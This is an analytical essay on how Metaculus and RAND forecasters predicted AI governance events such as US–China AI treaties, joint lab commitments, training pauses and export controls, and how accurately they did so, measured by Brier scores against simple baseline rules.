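In March 2024 Metaculus opened a question on whether the US and China would both be party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, with a separate forecast for each of several years. The forecasts were almost the same in copies of *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* from October 2024 and July 2025. They were somewhat lower in a copy from 15 October 2025 of *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects related questions.

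| Date of copy | Party to a treaty, 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| 15 October 2025 | 16% | 25% | not shown |

Metaculus resolved the forecast for 2025 as No on 1 January 2025, so "2025" evidently means the start of that year, and the result covers less than ten months. The crowd's baseline score of 98.2 matches the score for a constant forecast of 1.2%. The crowd was correct, but the forecast was easy because major treaties usually take years to negotiate.

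A separate question covers only whether the two countries will have signed such a treaty. In the October 2025 copy, the forecasts are 26% before 2030 and 40% before 2035, about ten to fifteen points higher than those for being party to one. A gap makes sense, since a government can sign a treaty and fail to ratify it, and US ratification needs two thirds of the Senate. But only 22 people had forecast on one question and 26 on the other, so the size of the gap may not mean much.

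Forecasters think a treaty that limits AI is less likely than one that might only monitor it. In June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance to a US–China agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029, according to a side panel on Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*. On another question, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance to a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) before 2030. These are the latest figures for both questions.

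By then the two governments had started a dialogue on AI. *China, US launch AI dialogue* reported on it and on Chinese experts' views around the time of Trump's visit in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two sides use dialogue to compare risks and ways of reducing them, and says any understandings might stop short of formal commitments. It cites the 2024 declaration by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was not a formal agreement. A similar declaration about AI would not make either country party to a treaty.

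### Joint statements and pauses by AI labs

Metaculus also asked in May 2023 whether three or more "Frontier AI Labs" would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. According to Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, only OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind met the definition at the time, so three of the four would have had to sign. The requirement became easier to meet as more labs qualified, and by November 2025 forecasters expected six frontier labs at the end of the year.

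Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* had a forecast of 17.2% on 22 December 2024 and resolved No. Side panels on other questions show the forecast at 10% in June 2025 and 4% in mid-September, and a Metaculus copy from 2 November shows 0.5%. If the 17.2% chance had been spread evenly over the question's remaining time, the forecast would have fallen to about 10% in June and 5% in mid-September simply because less time was left. Forecasters therefore seem to have learned little in those nine months that changed their minds.

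In Metaculus' conditional question *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 15 forecasters expected AGI in May 2030 if three labs committed to constraining capabilities and in April 2028 if they did not. The gap gives some idea of how much the forecasters thought such a commitment would matter, but the comparison is shaky because they could have kept updating the 2028 forecast after Metaculus annulled the 2030 one.

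In July 2026, employees of AI companies issued a statement on slowing AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories, some of them senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The statement would not have counted even with a later deadline, because the companies themselves made no commitment and it did not ask them to hold back any capability.

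Forecasters considered a pause in training even less likely. The question was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026, citing safety. A pause of any length by one lab would count, according to Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. Even so, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) showed a 2.5% chance in June 2025 and 0.1% by October. No copy of the question page shows how it resolved.

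In an earlier question, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether the same three labs would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. It resolved No for all three. Anthropic's shutdown of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 would have fit the question poorly even with a later deadline, because the company was following a government order and disputed the danger.

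Questions about some weaker commitments are still open. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 22% chance that the chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would publicly commit to specific limits on the autonomy of the company's AI before 2027, up from 15% a month earlier. In June 2026 Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* gave an 11% chance that every frontier lab would be working with another on safety research at the start of 2030, up from 7% in November 2025.

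### Outside testing and safety teams

Metaculus also asked which leading AI companies would have their models evaluated for dangerous behaviour before 2026. In October 2025 the forecasts were 20% for Google DeepMind, 4% for Microsoft and 3% for xAI. These figures come from a side panel that leaves out 14 other options, and no copy of the page shows the outcomes.

These numbers seem very low if any outside safety test would have counted. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had been working with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The criteria may have required something more formal, or forecasters may have doubted these three companies in particular. Forecasters have also become more pessimistic about later years. In June 2026 they gave a 75% chance that a frontier model would be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation, up from 51% a year earlier.

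In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the probability that at least one leading AI lab would have no internal safety team at 64% for 2026, 37% for 2030 and 20% for 2036. The falling percentages mean that they treated each year separately and expected the problem to become rarer. By June 2026 the answer for 2026 was Yes, and the forecast for 2030 had dropped to 28%.

No copy names the lab that decided this outcome, so the outcome is not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had disbanded its safety staff. *Metaculus launches Future of AI series* includes lab safety teams among the series' topics, and the research list behind the series defines a leading lab by the training runs it has carried out. If Metaculus kept that definition, a company little known outside the field could qualify with a large enough model.

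### Frontier labs outside the democracies

A similar definition settled the question by PeterWildeford (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, which opened on 2 May 2023. "Frontier" referred to the computing power a lab used for training, so a lab's model did not have to match the best American ones. Metaculus resolved the question Yes on 6 September, with the forecast at 85%. The deciding event was almost certainly the release that same day of the language model Falcon 180B by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A commenter on Manifold's *By 2028, which country other than USA/China will be most important* also wrote that the United Arab Emirates had the first frontier model outside the US under a related Metaculus question.

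The question resolved so quickly that many forecasters probably hadn't updated after the news, which makes the 85% a better sign of foresight than the 99% on foundation models. The companion question by dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?*, had 136 forecasters and ended at 83%. Metaculus resolved it Yes on 28 May 2024, nineteen months before the deadline, but no copy names the lab that qualified.

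## How accurate the crowd was over the resolved questions

Only twelve yes/no questions related to AI governance have both an official resolution on record and at least one forecast to score. The table gives the crowd's probability of Yes at an earlier date and at the latest date available, with a Brier score for each.

| Question | Earlier forecast | Brier | Latest forecast | Brier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
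| US limits on compute capacity before 2026 | 0.6% (Sept 2025) | 0.00 | 0.1% (Oct 2025) | 0.00 | No |
| Joint statement by three frontier labs before 2026 | 10% (June 2025) | 0.01 | 0.5% (Nov 2025) | 0.00 | No |
| US limits on Chinese developers' cloud access before 2025 | 11% (Sept 2024) | 0.01 | 1% (final) | 0.00 | No |
| US–China AI treaty by the start of 2025 | 1% (Oct 2024) | 0.00 | – | – | No |
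| A leading lab with no safety team in 2026 | 64% (Sept 2025) | 0.13 | – | – | Yes |
| Biden's AI order revoked or amended before Nov 2028 | – | – | 88.5% (final, Jan 2025) | 0.01 | Yes |
| EU AI Act rules on foundation models | – | – | 99% (final, July 2024) | 0.00 | Yes |
| European Parliament mandate for the AI Act | – | – | 62% (final, June 2023) | 0.14 | Yes |
| European Parliament text on AI personhood | – | – | 25% (final, Feb 2017) | 0.56 | Yes |
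| Large Chinese order for US or allied AI chips before 2027 | – | – | 50% (final) | 0.25 | Yes |
| Frontier lab in a non-democracy before 2026 | – | – | 85% (final, Sept 2023) | 0.02 | Yes |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | – | – | 83% (final, May 2024) | 0.03 | Yes |

The forecast on Biden's order comes from Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), which had 31 forecasters and resolved on the day Trump took office. By then the election had made a repeal likely, so forecasting one at 88.5% took little foresight.

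The ten latest forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.10, and the five earlier ones have a mean of 0.03. The two sets mostly cover different questions, and four of the five earlier forecasts are for things that never happened, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the crowd got worse as events approached. On the three questions with both forecasts, the mean improved from 0.007 to almost zero. One old question, about the 2017 vote on AI personhood, accounts for more than half of the total error in the latest forecasts, and without it their mean would be 0.05.

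### The missing questions

Some resolved questions are missing because their stored copies show the result but no forecast. One is Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier*. Another is *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023), which resolved Yes for OpenAI and No for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third is *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (RyanBeck, 2023), which was about how many developers would say they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI.

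A larger group of questions has forecasts but no recorded resolution. It includes those on training licences, GPU reporting, export controls on generative AI, foreign access to APIs and a federal AI bill.

These gaps distort the sample. Most of the stored copies date from autumn 2025 or earlier, so they show questions that resolved Yes ahead of their deadlines as resolved, but questions that were heading for No at the end of 2025 as still open. That is probably why eight of the twelve outcomes in the table are Yes, even though most of the proposed American restrictions failed. If the questions on licences, API access, a federal bill and a pause in training all resolved No, adding their last forecasts would cut the mean from 0.10 to 0.07, but the improvement would come from four forecasts made when there was hardly any time left.

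Annulment also removes questions from the accuracy record. The crowd was at 90%, with a range of 82% to 99%, when Metaculus annulled the question on whether the government would find that a model had passed 10²⁶ operations. The 90% forecast would have earned a Brier score of 0.01 if the question had resolved Yes and 0.81 if it had resolved No.

### How far one disputed word can move the score

Four of the questions from May 2023 had the same deadline, the end of 2025, and have forecasts attributed to December 2024.

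| Question | Forecast | Brier if No | Brier if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | 0.1% | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Joint statement by labs | 17.2% | 0.030 | 0.686 |
| GPU reporting | 21.1% | 0.045 | 0.623 |
| Export controls on generative AI | 75% | 0.563 | 0.063 |

The official record is enough to determine the outcomes of only the first two of the four questions. Both resolved No, and their mean Brier score is 0.015. The GPU reporting question very likely resolved No as well, because the draft rule depended on an order that Trump repealed, and traders on Manifold put their copy of the question at 3% in December 2025. If all four questions resolved No, the mean Brier score is 0.16. If only the export controls question resolved Yes, it is 0.03.

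The crowd's measured accuracy on export controls depends on whether the government "enacted" a rule that it issued and then declined to enforce. The same forecasts score very well on one reading and only moderately well on the other, where a single question accounts for almost 90% of the error.

For a forecast *p*, the Brier scores after a Yes and a No differ by |1 − 2*p*|, which is 0.5 at 75%. Reversing one disputed resolution at that forecast therefore changes the mean score over *n* questions by 0.5/*n*. That is 0.125 with four questions, 0.05 with ten and 0.005 with a hundred.

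Two of the December figures may be wrong. The Metaculus page copy that gives 0.1% for compute limits is catalogued under 22 December 2024, but its layout matches copies from autumn 2025, and a panel on will_aldred's cloud question showed 0.6% in September 2025. The 17.2% also appears in a Metaculus copy from June 2025, as the top of the range around a forecast of 10%, so somebody may have mistaken the top of the range for the forecast. Neither problem matters much here, because replacing 0.1% with 5% and 17.2% with 10% would only change the mean after four Noes from 0.159 to 0.155.

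### Would a simple rule have done better?

A crowd of forecasters ought to beat a rule that takes no effort, such as giving every question the same probability.

| Forecaster | Four questions, all No | Four questions, only export controls Yes | Ten latest forecasts from the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 5% | 0.0025 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

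The crowd beats a forecast of 50% on every question in every case, but that is an easy baseline to beat, since nobody thinks a cap on private computing is as likely as not. Forecasting 5% on every question scores almost perfectly if all four questions resolved No. It does much worse than the crowd if the export controls question resolved Yes, and it scores very poorly on the ten latest forecasts, where seven outcomes were Yes.

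The comparison with 5% is also unfair to the crowd, because that number is chosen after seeing a string of proposals fail, while the forecasters had to commit themselves beforehand. Someone who used the outcomes in the same way for only the ten latest forecasts would choose 70%, the share that resolved Yes, and score 0.21.

A fair rule for comparison has to be fixed in advance, and Metaculus' spring 2023 workshop on AI policy comes close to supplying one. It concluded that meaningful American action before 2027 was unlikely unless an AI incident came first. Most of its forecasts for particular policies were between 7% and 15%, so "always forecast 10%" is a reasonable summary. On the four questions, that rule scores 0.01 if all resolved No and 0.21 if export controls resolved Yes. Even against this rule, whether the crowd did better depends on how the disputed export controls question resolved.

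### Related questions, short deadlines and small crowds

The mean of 0.10 for the ten latest forecasts has a standard error of about 0.06, so another ten questions of the same kind could easily have given 0.05 or 0.15. This calculation understates the uncertainty because it treats the questions as independent.

Many governance questions depend on the same events. Compute limits, licences, GPU reporting and restrictions on APIs all required an American government willing to restrict AI, and the 2024 election affected every one of them. Some questions are close to duplicates, such as the two that Metaculus asked about foreign access to APIs. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about

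*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. Nobody has measured ρ for these questions. If it were 0.3, ten questions would carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

Short deadlines make some forecasts easy. The crowd's 1% forecast for a US–China treaty by the start of 2025 is no evidence that the same people can judge the chance of one by 2035. All the earlier forecasts in the table were made within about seven months of their deadlines, so the table barely tests longer-range forecasting.

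Some of the crowds were also small. Only 29 people forecast on the Chinese chip order, so five or six of them could have moved the median noticeably. Only 11 forecast on Metaculus' conditional question *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, which was about a US–China AI treaty in the event of a ban or sale. It resolved No with the forecast at 1%. Counting it separately would credit the crowd twice for one correct opinion about treaties.

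### Earlier studies of AI questions

The best-known assessment of the crowd on AI is Metaculus' own review from 2023. It covered 64 resolved yes/no questions, which drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, and 88 numerical ones. On the yes/no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, averaged over the time each question was open. For the numerical questions, the review averaged the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, much better than the 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the range.

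The review was partly a reply to a critic who had found a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of AI questions and called it near chance. Metaculus answered that the smaller set was unrepresentative and that 0.207 was clearly better than 0.25. It also pointed out that even an ideal forecaster scores poorly on hard questions. Someone who knows that an event has exactly a 50% chance can expect a score no better than 0.25. In a simulation, a perfectly calibrated crowd (one whose 70% forecasts, for example, come true 70% of the time) scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of runs.

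Metaculus was right that its figure was better than a coin flip, but a 17% improvement over always forecasting 50% is modest, and that is an easy baseline to beat. If a third of the questions had resolved Yes, a forecaster who always gave 33% would have scored 0.222, not much worse than the crowd. The simulation also somewhat weakens the company's case, since it shows that 64 questions are too few to say whether the crowd was well calibrated. Three people who worked for Metaculus wrote the review, and a reader who asked for the data pointed out the conflict of interest.

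The since-retired "Metaculus prediction", which weighted forecasters by their track records, scored clearly better on the yes/no questions (0.182) but slightly worse on the numerical ones (0.103). Track records may therefore help identify who is right on AI.

These results are limited evidence of how accurate the crowd was on governance questions. The review lists legislation and export bans among the eight subjects its AI questions covered, but gives no question count or accuracy score for either. Of the twelve questions in the table above, only the one on AI personhood had resolved before 2023.

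Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus the same year. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved without ambiguity. The analysis mainly scored the Metaculus prediction at the time each question closed, which makes forecasters look more accurate. No newer study appears to score Metaculus's governance questions separately.

### The RAND crowd

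The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its own crowd similar questions about 2025 and published the official outcomes beside the final forecasts. One question, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, covered AI chips, cloud access and model weights. The controls had to apply broadly, rather than to one country or company, and take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025, so the AI Diffusion Rule of January did not count. The crowd's final forecast was 5%, and no such controls took effect.

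The crowd's final forecast of 5% was much more accurate than its forecast in May. On 11 December the crowd was at 10%, which was 45 points lower than on 9 May, according to a user's summary page on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site. It must therefore have been at about 55% on 9 May, four days before the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The Brier score for 55% is 0.30, compared with 0.0025 for 5%. The passing of time alone would have lowered the forecast from 55% to about 7% by 11 December, so the crowd may have learned little beyond the fact that nothing had happened yet.

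The RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved a question on a federal AI law as No. The final forecast on that question was 1%, the same as the Metaculus crowd's last known figure. RAND's resolution is the closest thing to an official answer to the Metaculus question, although the Metaculus criteria may have been looser.

Both crowds had trouble forecasting export controls. The RAND question had a clear answer, so disputed wording can't explain why its forecasters leaned the wrong way in May 2025. The Metaculus crowd's 75% forecast from December 2024 would be a similar mistake if administrators resolved its question as No.

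### Is politics harder to forecast than AI?

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with a good record of predicting AI have mostly been right about the technology. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. It correctly predicted that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. It also predicted a large surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, and neither happened as described. Nardo finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*, a later scenario by Kokotajlo and others. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, which has not happened.

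Forecasters can forecast technical progress by extending a trend on a graph, but they have no comparable method for political questions such as who shapes Trump's views on AI or whether the US and China will negotiate.

Other evidence supports the technical half of the argument. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a survey whose typical participant was a junior AI professional worried about advanced AI. The median forecast was close to the result on most of the five benchmarks related to AI research. However, the score of 0.207 in Metaculus' 2023 review, from a set of questions that included AI capabilities, gives little reason to think AI is easy to forecast.

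The resolved governance questions weakly support Nardo's view. Two of the ten latest forecasts, on frontier labs in China and in non-democracies, were largely about who could afford a big enough training run. Their mean Brier score is 0.03, against 0.12 for the other eight. But two questions are too few to prove much, and excluding the personhood vote lowers the mean for the other group to 0.06.

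A scenario writer also has to describe what will change, and loses credibility if it doesn't. A Metaculus forecaster answering yes/no questions can do well by predicting that nothing will happen, and from 2023 to 2025 this often worked. The crowd could therefore score well on political questions in those years without understanding politics. In a proper test, the same people would answer political and technical questions with similar deadlines and similar shares of Yes outcomes, but no such test is on record.

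If Nardo is right that AI politics was dormant until mid-2026, the questions that closed at the end of 2025 come from an unusually quiet period. A forecaster who concluded from them that governments rarely restrict AI would have been badly prepared for June 2026, when the US ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

### What AI forecasters add

AI systems now also forecast on Metaculus. *AI forecasting in 2026* brings together eleven analyses, including four quarterly contests between bots and professional forecasters, and finds that the professionals still outperform the bots. One of its sources is FutureEval, a leaderboard that ranks AI models on most open Metaculus questions.

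The overall rankings cover questions on many subjects, so they do not show how well the bots forecast laws or treaties. A quarterly contest also tends to use questions that resolve within months, so doing well in it is little evidence of skill at forecasting legislation several years away. Two of the findings could still help people who forecast on governance.

Platt scaling adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a curve fitted to past errors. In one study, it improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Fitting a reliable curve requires many resolved questions, and a dozen governance questions would not be enough.

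Among the winning bots in autumn 2025, the habit most closely linked to better results was keeping forecasts from going too near 0% or 100% (a correlation of 0.48). The case for such a cap is stronger when wording can decide the outcome. A forecaster who gave 0.1% to a proposal that seemed dead would get a baseline score of −897 if administrators resolved the question as Yes because of a half-forgotten rule. Capping the forecast at 2% would limit the loss to −464, and would lower the score by less than three points if the question resolved as No.

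Two governance questions from November 2025 included bots in their combined forecasts. One was about systemic-risk designations in the EU, and the other was about US reporting rules for foundation models. Neither has a recorded outcome, so no governance forecast that included bots has a score yet.
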